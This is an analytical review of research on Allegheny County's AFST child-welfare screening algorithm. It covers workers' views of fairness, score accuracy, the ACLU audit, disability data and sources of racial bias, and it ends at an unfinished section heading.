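The researchers asked about fairness late in the visit, after showing workers statistics that compared the AFST's recommendations for Black and white children with the decisions staff had made from 2016 to 2018. The statistics showed a smaller racial gap in the workers' decisions than the score alone would have produced. The researchers asked for a reaction, then asked how workers used the AFST to keep decisions fair. So workers had been thinking about race, and had just seen a flattering result, when they described their idea of fairness. A more open first question might have brought more answers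 about poverty or how callers treat families.

The statistics also predate the visits. They cover the AFST's first version, which the county had replaced by then. At least four of the nine screeners had started the job after the period covered, so they were explaining decisions other people had made.

The researchers needed the county's permission to enter the office and its help to get data, but they did the analysis and writing independently. Workers took part voluntarily, and the office asked the researchers not to pay them. The papers give very little personal detail about the workers, to stop managers and colleagues from identifying them, so readers can't tell whether Black and white workers held different views. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that none of the researchers is Black and that no child welfare agency has investigated any of them, which may have affected what workers were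 willing to tell them about race.

The interviews in both papers followed the conversation rather than a fixed questionnaire, so a count such as "five call screeners" means that five people expressed a view, and the other four did not necessarily disagree.

### Two studies that asked about fairness directly

*Qualitative Exploration of Decision-Making Experiences Among Child Welfare Workers* (Ahn, Putnam-Hornstein and McCroskey, 2023) reports on focus groups with ten workers who had each spent at least six months at one public agency in California. In response to questions that did not mention a score, the workers discussed the decisions they make, what fairness means when they make them, how they feel about the agency's policies in that light, and what ideally fair decision-making would look like.

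The workers defined fairness as "promoting equitable outcomes among children and families whose circumstances may widely vary." Because this definition emphasizes outcomes, two families with the same allegation could fairly get different decisions if, for example, one had a grandmother nearby who could look after the children and the other had nobody. The workers also described using far more information than their agency's data systems hold. In the project's journal article, *Qualitative exploration of child welfare workers’ decision-making experiences and perspectives on fairness*, Ahn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone building new decision tools should start from this kind of frontline experience.

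Ten people at one agency can't represent California's child welfare workers, and some of them may not have screened calls. Focus group participants also hear one another's answers, so a shared definition may be a compromise that few of them would have offered alone.

By contrast, the 2021 study by Cheng and colleagues presented formal definitions of fairness to people one by one. The researchers recruited eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. The students came from four public universities, and the parents came through parent groups and the researchers' social media. The study did not recruit at a hotline. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded parents who had dealt with Allegheny County's child welfare system, so the sample lacks the parents whom the AFST affects most.

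Each participant spent about 90 minutes on a video call, looking at artificial cases modeled on Allegheny's records. The researchers explained three definitions of fairness and asked whether a fair algorithm should meet each one. They repeated the question for five traits: the child's age, the child's gender, the family's race, the family's use of public assistance and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

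| A fair algorithm should... | Support across all five traits | Support when the trait is race |
|---|---|---|
| have equal error rates across groups | 66.7% | 8 of 12 |
| flag equal shares of each group (statistical parity) | 43.3% | 6 of 12 |
| not use the trait at all | 41.7% | 6 of 12 |

Equal error rates had the most support, but for race the lead was only two people. The researchers found little division between parents and social workers. Of the four people who rejected equal error rates, two were parents and two came from the social-work group. Those were half of the parents and a quarter of the others, but in a sample of 12 a difference of that size could easily be chance. The study gives no good reason to think that parents and workers want different things, but it was too small to show a difference if there was one.

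People who favored equal error rates generally wanted the algorithm to be as accurate as possible for everyone, and most did not want to make it less accurate for one group to match another. A county may have to do that to equalize the rates, in which case these supporters might no longer favor equal rates. One student opposed requiring equal rates because she wanted to know where the tool was weak, and forcing the rates to match would hide that.

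Statistical parity, which means flagging the same share of each group, divided people more. Only half of the participants thought fairness required it for racial groups, even though the large number of Black children in foster care is among the most common arguments that the system is biased. Opponents often said that some groups, especially young children, face more danger than others. Cheng and colleagues contrast these views with an earlier survey of the public about criminal risk and skin cancer screening, in which statistical parity came closest to people's idea of fairness.

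The yes-or-no answers are less firm than they look, because participants understood the questions in different ways. Some thought they were being asked whether equal rates were enough to make an algorithm fair, some whether equal rates were necessary, and others whether someone should force the rates to be equal. One father answered "no" to statistical parity every time but complained that this made him sound opposed to equal rates, when he only thought that a fair algorithm did not need them.

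The researchers also showed participants 14 fixed pairs of cases and asked which family, if either, the algorithm should prioritize. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two families differed only by race, at least ten of the 12 gave them the same priority. Half of the participants had also said that a fair algorithm should know a family's race. These answers are compatible, because people can agree that race by itself should not change the result and still disagree about whether an algorithm needs to know it to achieve that.

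### Should a worker consider race?

Allegheny's hotline staff also disagree about this. The table counts the answers they gave Cheng and colleagues (2022) about how they handle a family's race.

| What workers said | Call screeners (of 9) | Supervisors (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| They do not base screening decisions on race | 4 | 3 |
| They do not look at race at all | 2 | 3 |
| They consider race to correct for bias in reporting | 5 | None reported |

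Some workers think a decision is fair if they make it without looking at a family's race. "I have no idea what races people are," one supervisor said. Five call screeners think this approach overlooks prejudice that may have shaped a report before it reaches them. "Colorblind assessment also feels like it's ignoring the point," one of them said.

One person can belong in more than one row. One screener said the office treats all cases alike, then described a caller who has little contact with other cultures and is shocked to hear a Black parent swear at a child. The screener thought swearing at children was tacky, but would want to know whether the child was hurt. The screener does not count a family's race for or against it, but does use it to judge how far to trust the caller. Cheng and colleagues (2022) think most of the five consider race in this limited sense.

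All five are call screeners, but supervisors make the final decision, and three of the four supervisors said they do not look at race. A screener's suspicion that a caller is prejudiced may affect the outcome only if the screener puts it in the report or raises it with the supervisor. One screener complained of having "very limited power" over what happens next.

Workers may have understated or overstated how much they consider race. Anti-discrimination law applies to child welfare investigations, and Cheng and colleagues (2022) note that it may lead workers to ignore race or only to say that they do, so the first two rows are hard to take at face value. The five who said they consider race had less legal reason to say so, which makes their answers somewhat more convincing. But they had also just seen statistics about racial gaps, and may have made race sound more important than it is on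 an ordinary shift.

"Considering race" can also mean opposite things. One student in the 2021 study by Cheng and colleagues wanted the algorithm to prioritize people of color over white people, reasoning that they are more likely to need help. The student saw a high-risk label as a way to get that help, but it would also send more Black families for investigation. The Allegheny screener in the swearing example saw investigation as something to spare a family, and would consider race as a reason to doubt the call, which would send fewer Black families for investigation.

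### How these ideas compare with the formal definitions

The workers who do not look at race come closest to a formal definition of fairness, which is to leave race out of the inputs. This approach has the same weakness whether a worker judges a family or a model scores it, because jail records and past referrals may still reflect race.

The five screeners are, in effect, applying the idea of calibration to what callers say, although this match is less obvious. Suppose that callers make the same vague allegation about 20 white families and 40 Black families. In each group, ten families have a child in danger, and the other calls come from people who misjudged a safe home. The allegation then points to real danger half the time for white families but only a quarter of the time for Black families. A screener who ignores race gives both reports the same weight, even though the report about a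 white family is twice as likely to involve a child in danger.

Ten of the 40 Black families do have a child in danger, and the allegation looks the same for them as for the other 30. A screener who asks for more evidence before investigating a Black family will therefore spare some safe families an investigation but miss some endangered children. A screener who ignores race and investigates every one of these reports will have the same error rates for both groups. Each side can therefore cite a formal definition of fairness, and the two definitions conflict here because the share of families with a child in danger differs between the groups.

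Applied this way, both definitions also cover only families who have already been referred, so they leave out unfairness in who gets reported. In the example, callers wrongly reported three times as many safe Black families as safe white ones, which the five screeners see as the main unfairness.

Case-by-case judgment is harder to match with a definition of fairness. Cheng and colleagues (2022) watched a screener review a report that a single mother was using drugs and neglecting her four children. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because the drug allegation came with young children, a recent truancy report and serious dental problems. The screener said that only one or two of these would not have been enough. One supervisor thought this way of working had also narrowed the racial gap, though nobody had intended it to.

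A model could in principle give extra weight to a combination like that one. It is harder to model a fact that matters in one family but not in another. In a case that Kawakami and colleagues observed, a parent had a criminal history but a clean record for the past ten years. Other details suggested that the parent had started a new life, so the screener disregarded the criminal history. The screener might have taken it seriously in a different family.

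The closest formal idea is that similar families should get similar scores. That rule needs a fixed measure of similarity, but this screener's measure changes with the circumstances. The rule would also allow a tool to give every family a 10, because it does not require different families to get different scores. Workers who judge case by case, and the California workers who said circumstances "widely vary," would find such a tool useless.

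Some people also call a score unfair because it is wrong about one family. A call screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a niece who has three children with three different fathers and is a good mother. The screener was sure the niece would get a high score if anyone reported her, and called that unfair. A student in the 2021 study called a low-risk prediction unfair because she thought the child was in danger, without comparing the case with any other. Group definitions of fairness do not treat a single mistake as unfair. A score can meet them while wrongly flagging many families, as long as it does so evenly across groups.

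None of the six definitions covers review by several people, because they apply to scores or decisions and not to how people reach them. In Allegheny, a supervisor reviews each referral, screeners ask one another for advice over the cubicle walls, and supervisors talk through cases they are unsure about. One screener said the process had "a lot of checks and balances," and another valued having supervisors with different backgrounds. Cheng and colleagues (2022) suspect that involving several people helps cancel out individual prejudices, but they did not test this. They also point out that more reviewers are unlikely to correct a bias built into everyone's training, and that a few supervisors still make most of the final decisions. Douglas County's RED teams make group discussion a standard part of screening, whereas in Allegheny much of it depends on who is sitting nearby.

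Eiermann and colleagues observe that theories of government by algorithm tend to focus more on fairness across a population than on the judgment of individual workers. The Allegheny interviews show a similar gap between population measures of fairness and workers' concerns. Cheng and colleagues (2022) do not report anyone asking for calibration, equal precision among flagged families or equal error rates. They also do not report anyone saying that staff should screen in the same share of Black and white children, although the interviewers had just shown participants those shares.

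This may have more to do with what workers can see than with what they value. Screeners handle one family at a time and rarely learn what happened afterwards, so they have no way to notice on the job that a score of 20 means different things for Black and white children. The participants in the 2021 study had no experience of seeing such differences either, but most supported equal error rates after a researcher drew them a diagram.

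## Which families do workers think the score rates too high or too low?

Workers' most common complaint is that the score is too high for families with a lot of system involvement and too low for families with little. Cheng and colleagues (2022) heard this from six of the nine call screeners and three of the four supervisors they interviewed in Allegheny County. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, made much the same criticism of their county's tool.

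The evidence supports part of this belief. Public records can raise a family's score, and families who pay for private care have fewer of these records. The research so far has not directly tested whether the higher scores overstate the danger to children.

### Public care leaves a record

The county's Data Warehouse records therapy that parents get through public programs, but usually not therapy covered by private insurance. One screener said a poor family on welfare would therefore score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, "Because those people go to private therapists." Another said that people without a history in county systems "could totally be away from Big Brother forever." Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, said in the 2022 article that WHYY carried that people involved with public systems would get higher scores than white middle-class people, who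 have less contact with those systems.

Missing records can make a model rate some families too low and others too high. Suppose the hotline receives reports about 1,000 families, and a parent in 200 of them has a serious mental illness. Half of those parents use public treatment and half use private treatment. Children enter foster care in 10 percent of the families with the illness and 4 percent of the others. The model has records only of public treatment, so it can identify the 100 publicly treated families, and it correctly gives them a 10 percent risk. It can't distinguish the 100 privately treated families from the 800 families without the illness, so it gives all 900 the same risk, 4.7 percent.

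Workers are right that privately treated families score too low. Publicly treated families score too high only by comparison, because 10 percent is accurate for them. A score overstates a family's risk only if something else goes wrong, such as the model giving weight to a problem the family has since overcome.

Workers also described families whom the score rated too high. One screener told Cheng and colleagues about parents whom the county had just investigated and found to be providing for their children. An anonymous caller then made the same allegation again, and the family's score was high. Pennsylvania law requires unfounded reports to be removed from the records the model uses, but Allegheny County DHS says this happens after a year and 120 days.

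Screeners had similar doubts in the AFST's first months. Hornby Zeller Associates, a firm the county hired to evaluate the rollout, surveyed them in 2016 and 2017. In the second survey, nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. They seemed to lack confidence in the score partly because it didn't allow for expected improvement, for example when a family was already getting services that helped.

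Cheng and colleagues watched one screener handle a referral for a family with an especially long record. A judge had told the county to look into the family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score before running the tool, which returned a 20. The screener still wanted to screen the referral out because the child was already incarcerated and an investigation would be no use.

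Cheng and colleagues treat this case as over-scoring. But the screener's reason for closing the referral would hold even if the prediction was right, because a child can be at high risk and still gain nothing from an investigation.

The county has defended high scores for children with long histories. It found that staff often screened out high-scoring referrals about older children when the allegations did not seem to them like abuse or neglect. Hospital records suggested that these children were still in danger. Under the AFST's first version, 0.65 percent of children with a placement score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of children with a score of 1. A long history can therefore be a sign of danger that the caller's allegation does not reveal. But the county, much like the screener, also thought that child welfare might be the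 wrong service for many of these young people, and that it should find a way to direct them to other help.

Cheng and colleagues observed another screener who thought a score was too low. A caller had reported a mother for not giving her daughter prescribed mental health medicine, and the referral fell under the low-risk protocol, which recommends screening it out. The screener considered the allegation serious, saw a similar earlier report, and decided to recommend an investigation. It is unclear whether missing records had lowered the score.

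A family with no public records gets no score rather than a low one. About 10 percent of referrals had no score as of April 2017. The workers' complaint about low scores therefore applies mainly to families with enough records for the model to produce a score but too few to reveal much about them.

### Old history and new crises in Douglas County

In the Douglas County meetings that Eiermann and colleagues studied, caseworkers said the score gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier reports and concerns about the parents' substance use "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Another team discussed a child who had been hurt in a fight with their mother and wanted to investigate regardless of the score. One caseworker guessed that the score "would be a 1" without the family's history.

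A divorce, or a parent's decision to stop taking medication, can put a child in danger before it shows up in any agency's records. Caseworkers in Douglas County were right that the Decision Aide could miss a new crisis, because it used no information from the current report, as their training explained. This criticism applied less to Allegheny's AFST after late 2018, when the county added the allegations to the tool's inputs.

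Caseworkers also thought a score could reflect the wrong adult. One team considered a score inflated because it included old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. The team thought the new stepparent, with whom the child was temporarily living, was more relevant. In another case, the parents had been sober for two weeks, and caseworkers suspected that the score was still high "probably because of the alcohol."

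These comments are better evidence of what caseworkers believe than of how often the tool is wrong. Caseworkers mostly offered them to explain why a score disagreed with a decision they had already reached. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone criticize a score that agreed with the team. Some caseworkers also blamed inputs the tool did not have, such as parents' criminal records.

### The county's reply about public benefits

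Allegheny County DHS denies that using public services always raises a family's score. In its 2019 answers to common questions, it said that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits such as food or cash assistance was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. It said the effect depends on who in the household received the service, what kind it was, and how much, how long and how recently they used it.

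For the other 55 percent of families, benefits either made no difference or went with a higher score. The comparison is also between families that are otherwise similar. One supervisor pointed out to Cheng and colleagues that the workers could still be right if "other things that are affecting that score" were more common among families on welfare. Public mental health records and criminal records are examples.

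Suppose receiving benefits takes one point off a family's score and having a public mental health record adds two. A family with both will score one point higher than a family with neither, even though the benefits lowered its score. If most families on benefits also have a mental health record, they will tend to score higher than other families. The county's reply and the workers' complaint can therefore both be true.

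The complaint about benefits was also partly out of date when workers made it in July 2021, since the county had dropped benefits data from the AFST in late 2018. The supervisor's explanation still applied, because the second version kept using jail, juvenile probation and child welfare records.

Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, said in the article carried by WHYY that her team was considering adding private insurance data to learn more about middle- and upper-income families. This could correct some scores that are too low, but it would also give the county medical information about more families. Dalton opposed telling parents their scores because she worried that it could discourage people from seeking services they need. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, said clients had already asked her whether the system was watching them because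 they had used public assistance or community programs.

### The ACLU's audit

The most detailed outside test of these beliefs is *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The audit criticizes the AFST and questions whether agencies should use such tools at all. But it uses the county's own data and the weights of the model in use in July 2021, when Cheng and colleagues visited the hotline.

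The auditors analyzed referrals from 2010 to 2014, almost the same data the developers had used to build the AFST's second version. The data included roughly 800 variables. The auditors used the 2021 model to calculate the scores the families would have received. They then removed some inputs, refitted the model by the same procedure and measured how much accuracy it lost. They also had three months of data from the tool's use in early 2021.

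They looked at three design choices: giving the whole household the score of its highest-scoring child, using criminal justice and behavioral health records, and including what the developers call "ever in" inputs, which mark whether a person has ever been in a system, however long ago.

| Share of referred households, 2010–2014 data | At least one Black member | No Black member |
|---|---|---|
| Would get the high-risk label | 33% | 20% |
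| Would get the high-risk label, among referrals with five or more children | 47.4% | 30% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has a record in the public benefits data | 97% | 80% |

The highest-child rule greatly widened the racial gap. When each child kept their own score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. Giving everyone in the household the highest child's score raised scores for all families, but more for Black households. Household size did not account for the gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

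The high-risk labels in the table are simulated because the AFST did not exist in those years, but scores from its first two years of use show a similar gap. WHYY reports that 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children scored high enough for the rule the county then called mandatory screen-in.

The family in the workers' comparison that has never used public programs is unusual at this hotline. Even among households with no Black member, 80 percent had a benefits record.

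The workers' complaint about old history best fits the "ever in" inputs. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail is permanently counted as having been there, even if no conviction followed. Dropping these inputs barely changed the model's accuracy. In pairs of one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, it ranked the removed child higher 73.9 percent of the time with the inputs and 73.7 percent without them. Dropping the juvenile probation data had the same small effect on accuracy, and it cut by more than 10 percent the share of families with a probation history who were labeled high-risk.

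The ACLU argues that when two models are about equally accurate, choosing the one that uses these records is a policy decision. In a shorter account, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who worked on the audit, write that the county could have used a less discriminatory tool without any meaningful loss of accuracy. This is a strong argument against the "ever in" inputs, because they mark families permanently and add little accuracy.

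But removing them would do little to close the racial gap. Among referrals with five or more children, the gap in high-risk labels fell only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. The remaining inputs probably carry much of the same information, which would explain why neither accuracy nor the gap changed much.

The audit does not show that families with these records score too high for their actual risk. Showing this would require a calibration check, which compares placements among families with the same score who do and do not have a jail record. The auditors instead reported accuracy overall and by race, and said they were not trying to judge whether the tool was fair. A calibration check would also have to use placement as the measure of danger, which many workers do not accept.

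The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received no reply when they published. A county spokesman also declined to answer detailed questions about the audit, according to the Associated Press' *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (March 2023).

The developers responded to one criticism in the audit, which had quoted their 2017 report calling a cut-off for selecting inputs "rather arbitrary." They told the Associated Press that the remark referred to work they had done over five years earlier with more than 800 possible inputs. After people in Los Angeles raised concerns about racial bias, the developers left criminal history and ZIP codes out of that county's model, but they kept using both in Pittsburgh. This supports the ACLU's view that an agency can choose which parts of a family's past to count.

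### Disability and mental health records

The model the ACLU audited had three inputs from behavioral health records: whether the child named as the victim had any such history, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how recently a parent had used the services. The auditors found several pairs of people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health record. The person linked to the record scored zero to three points higher.

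A three-point increase can move a family's score from 15 to 18, where the default becomes screen-in if a child is young enough. The audit shows that this can happen, but it compared too few matched pairs to estimate how often. The effect varies because the score is a rank, so the same small rise in predicted risk can raise one family's score by several points and leave another's unchanged. Removing the behavioral health data lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

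Other versions of the AFST used more of this information. The first included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that goes to many people with disabilities. Vaithianathan and colleagues left most of the behavioral health fields out of the second version. The ACLU says that by 2023 the county was using a third version that again included diagnoses. This conflicts with Rittenhouse and colleagues, who date the latest version to July 2019.

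The county has defended using such records, saying that disability data, when included, "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support, according to the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, also defended the practice, saying in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use.

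Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates. She and the county could both be right, because the AFST predicts placement. A 2012 federal report found rates of custody loss as high as 80 percent among parents with a psychiatric or intellectual disability. If courts remove these parents' children more readily than other children in similar danger, a parent's disability will help predict placement even if it doesn't help predict harm.

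Critics also argue that these inputs are illegal. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the Americans with Disabilities Act bars state and local governments from using screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Several people filed civil rights complaints about the AFST with the U.S. Justice Department in the fall of 2022. By March 2023 the department was investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups, the Associated Press reported. Frank, who filed some of the complaints, said the investigation had formally opened that February. The department declined to comment. The ABA Journal's article, from the winter of 2023–24, appears to be the latest public news of the investigation, and the department does not seem to have announced any findings.

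One of Frank's complaints was on behalf of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose baby the county took into foster care in November 2021 after a hospital treated her for dehydration. Both parents have disabilities. Frank said a caseworker told them "the machine" had labeled them high risk, although under the county's rules only screening staff can see the score. The county has not disclosed whether there was a score or what it was.

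The Hackneys later sued the county for disability discrimination. According to Ward (2024), in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*, the lawsuit is about how people treated them. It alleges that a nurse objected to sending the baby home because the family "all seem to have disabilities," and that a caseworker misunderstood how often the parents fed her. If the allegations are true, staff made unfair assumptions about disabled parents, but we can learn little about the score from them.

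Hotline workers brought up mental health care mainly as another kind of public record, alongside welfare and jail. Mostly lawyers, researchers and advocates have objected that the score discriminates against people with disabilities. These concerns could lead to opposite remedies. Adding private insurance data might satisfy the screener who complained about private therapists, but it would bring more disability data into these models, and LaLiberte objects to using any.

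## Does the racial bias come from reporters, workers or the score?

Allegheny County workers who think the score is racially biased mostly blame the people who report families and the outside agencies that keep records on them. Several hospital studies give this view some support, finding that doctors were quicker to suspect abuse when a child was Black. But researchers have also found racial disparities in child welfare workers' own decisions, which supply part of the data behind the score. Others argue that most of the gap reflects greater need among Black children. Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these adds to the racial gap in Allegheny's scores.

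### What the workers believe

Five of the nine call screeners told Cheng and colleagues that the score was racially skewed partly because of prejudice in reporting and in medical and criminal records. This goes further than the complaint about system involvement, which is that a family can have a long record simply because it is poor and uses public services. These screeners meant that Black families also get records that white families in the same situation would not.

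One worker said that white children are reported less often and that, of the many reports about Black families, "a lot of them are bogus." Another called the AFST "very biased, but so is the world," and blamed "the people entering the information."

The researchers watched one screener handle a report about a white 15-year-old who had not seen a dentist in five years and needed nine root canals and seven fillings. The dentist's office had spent those years trying to get the boy to come in, but someone else made the report. The screener was sure the dentist had not reported the case "because he's white."

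The dentist may have had other reasons for not reporting, and the screener had no way to compare how the same office treated Black patients. But the missing report could have affected the family's score. If the dentist had reported the boy at age 11, his family would have had a child welfare record by the time of this call, and the AFST counts such records. A Black family whose dentist did report the same problem would have a longer record at its next referral. Biased reporting can therefore widen the gap in scores both by adding records for Black families and by leaving them out for white ones.

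### Are reporters biased?

The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. Lane, Rubin and colleagues (2002), in *Racial Differences in the Evaluation of Pediatric Fractures for Physical Abuse*, reviewed the charts of 388 children under three with fractures. According to the editorial *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine*, Black and Latino children were eight times as likely as white children to get a skeletal survey, a set of X-rays that can reveal hidden injuries. The editorial adds that doctors were four times as likely to report them to child protective services, regardless of their insurance or how likely it was that someone had caused the injury.

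HealthDay's *Doctors Likelier to Suspect Minorities of Child Abuse* gives a threefold difference in reports. The larger figures may be odds ratios, which exaggerate differences when an event is common. If doctors report half of one group and a fifth of another, they report the first group 2.5 times as often, but its odds of being reported are four times as high.

Cindy Christian, who co-wrote the study, told HealthDay that doctors were probably reporting too many minority toddlers with accidental injuries and "missing some of the abused white children." The screener's worry about the dentist was also that abuse of white children gets missed. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite two studies, from 1985 and 1999, that also suggest doctors report Black children more readily or overlook abuse of white children.

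Later studies found smaller or less consistent differences. *Health Inequities in Pediatric Trauma* reviews a 2018 study of young patients with head injuries at 18 hospital sites. Minority patients were twice as likely as white patients to be evaluated and reported for abuse, but the disparities were significant at only two sites and almost entirely involved patients at low risk of having been abused. The disparities among low-risk patients fit the screener's remark about bogus reports. Their concentration at two sites suggests that the problem may lie more with particular hospitals than with doctors in general.

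*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study. The researchers used national records of injured children admitted to hospital in five years between 2006 and 2019, a sample that represents more than 600,000 patients. The odds that a hospital recorded suspected abuse were 75 percent higher for Black children than for white children. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, local income, insurance, the severity of the injury and the type of hospital, the odds were 10 percent higher. They say adjusting for more factors might shrink the difference further.

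That drop may mean that doctors are responding to the injury and the child's age, which would be reasonable. Or it may mean that they are quicker to suspect families on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, which covered 77 percent of the suspected cases and 42 percent of the others. In that case, adjusting for insurance would remove part of the bias the study was meant to measure. *Perceived social risk in medical decision-making for physical child abuse* also points out that hospital records may leave out real warning signs that a doctor noticed.

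These studies are an imperfect test of what the Allegheny screeners believe. A doctor who suspects that someone broke a toddler's leg is alleging abuse, while staff use the score mainly for neglect referrals, many of which come from teachers, police officers and relatives. A doctor's report can still raise a family's score the next time someone calls, but a study of fractures can't show how often teachers misjudge Black families. There is less evidence about criminal records. The ACLU audit found jail records more often in referred households with a Black member, but that alone doesn't show whether police treated similar people differently.

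In the developers' 2018 audit of the score, Black children with a score of 20 entered foster care more often than white children with the same score. If callers had filled Black families' records with baseless reports, the Black children should have entered it less often. This counts against the idea that baseless reports are the main problem, but only if investigators and courts treat Black and white children alike.

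### Are workers biased?

Baron and colleagues found that in Michigan, calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They attribute 13 to 19 percent of that gap to call screeners and the rest to investigators.

To compare children at the same risk, the researchers used the fact that the hotline assigns calls to screeners almost at random, and extrapolated from screeners whose calls rarely lead to placement. They estimated that 12.9 percent of the Black children and 14.1 percent of the white children reported to the hotline would be investigated again within six months if they stayed at home. By this measure, the white children were at slightly higher risk.

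The researchers could then work out the screen-in rate by subtraction. Out of 1,000 Black children, about 129 would face a new investigation if they stayed at home. If, for example, the records show that 40 of those 129 were screened out, staff must have screened in the other 89, or 69 percent. The researchers made the same calculation for white children, and for children of each race who would not face a new investigation. Investigators also get cases in rotation within each area, so the researchers could repeat the method for placement decisions.

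The table gives the rate for Black children minus the rate for white children, in percentage points.

| Decision in Michigan | All children | Children who would not be investigated again | Children who would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners send the call for investigation | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Investigators place an investigated child | 1.7 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| A call ends in placement | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

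Screeners contribute little to the final placement gap because few investigations lead to placement. They screen in about five more Black children in every 100, but investigators place only 3 to 4 percent of the children they investigate. The extra screening accounts for roughly 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points of the 1.1-point total gap. The 5-point gap in screening still matters, because an investigation is a burden even when the child stays at home.

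The two groups of workers also differ in which children they treat unequally. The racial gap in investigators' decisions is concentrated among children who would face another investigation. Across all calls, 8.5 percent of the Black children in that group entered foster care, compared with 4.5 percent of the white children. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved outcomes for children in such cases, so Baron and colleagues suggest that workers may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes. The gap in screeners' decisions is at least as large among children who would not be investigated again as among those who would, so their extra attention to Black families falls on many homes that probably did not need an investigation.

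Among the higher-risk children, white investigators placed Black children at a rate 8.4 points higher than white children, while Black investigators placed Black children at a rate 5.7 points lower. The researchers inferred investigators' race from their names and did not report a similar comparison for screeners.

If the Allegheny screeners are right about callers, these estimates are probably too low. The researchers count a child as at risk if there is a new investigation, which usually begins when someone reports the family again. Needless reports about Black families would make safe Black children look endangered and some of the extra placements look justified. In their 2024 paper on measuring race, Baron and colleagues found that investigators recorded a race that differed from the family's own answer for 8 to 9 percent of Black and white children. These errors also hid about 24 percent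 of the unwarranted disparity in placement.

The method also assumes that an investigation does not change the chance of a later one. The researchers tested this and found no clear effect, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a sizable one. Their result for screeners barely changes when they drop the extrapolation and calculate the widest possible range, about 4.95 to 5.1 points.

*The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) reports that Black children are overrepresented in most foster care systems because agencies investigate them much more often, and that investigators then remove Black and white children at similar rates. This is compatible with the Michigan finding, because equal removal rates are fair only if the investigated children face equal risk. In Michigan, the investigated white children had a higher risk than the investigated Black children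 (17.5 percent compared with 15.5 percent), so even equal removal rates would have meant treating Black families more strictly.

Allegheny's screeners already had a large racial gap in their decisions before the county introduced its score in August 2016, so the score can't have caused that gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that in the years before the change, they screened in referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. When the researchers calculated scores for those older referrals and compared referrals with similar scores, the gap was still 6 points. Among children with the same potential for maltreatment, it was between 8.8 and 10.5 points. Two of the three researchers built the AFST, and a large gap under the old system helps the case for their tool.

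### How workers' judgments get into the data

The screener who blamed "the people entering the information" meant people who report families, but child welfare staff enter information too. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) examined how staff do this with the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which investigators rate a family's risks from 0 to 5. More than 30 states have adopted WARM, and developers have since built some of its items into algorithms.

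The researchers reanalyzed about 2,000 cases from Washington State, comparing the caseworker's ratings on the form with an earlier research team's coding of the same caseworker's written notes. The two often disagreed. Caseworkers marked "no risk" on the form in 31.5 percent of cases where their notes described an unsafe home and in 27 percent of cases where their notes described economic hardship. There were also errors in the other direction. Caseworkers marked at least moderate risk in 45 percent of cases where their notes indicated no concern about whether a child could protect themselves.

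Some of these mismatches have innocent explanations. For example, a caseworker might record serious sexual abuse on the form but write in the notes that the child is now safe because the mother has removed the abuser. A model trained only on the form would still not account for the mother's action.

The researchers then built a statistical model of which items on the form best predicted the overall risk rating. Among the items that raised the rating, "cooperation with agency" had the strongest effect, with an odds ratio of 1.52. Caseworkers score this item themselves, and parents have no say in it. Parents rated uncooperative also tended to get worse ratings for parenting skills and nurturance. A parent who fears the agency or gets an unhelpful caseworker can therefore end up with a record that describes a dangerous home.

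The study did not test whether these ratings differ by race, so it shows how bias could enter the data, but not that racial bias did. The model also predicted one of a caseworker's ratings from the same caseworker's other ratings, so some agreement is expected. WARM is a different kind of tool from the AFST, which calculates its score from existing records and doesn't ask the screener to rate the parents.

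Workers' judgments also affect the AFST's scores. Its inputs include a family's child welfare history, which depends partly on what earlier screeners and investigators decided. Its developers trained it to predict placement, which begins with an investigator's judgment that a child is unsafe. If Allegheny's investigators resemble Michigan's, the model was trained on decisions that were harsher on Black families, and removing bias from callers' reports would not correct that.

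### Greater need or discrimination?

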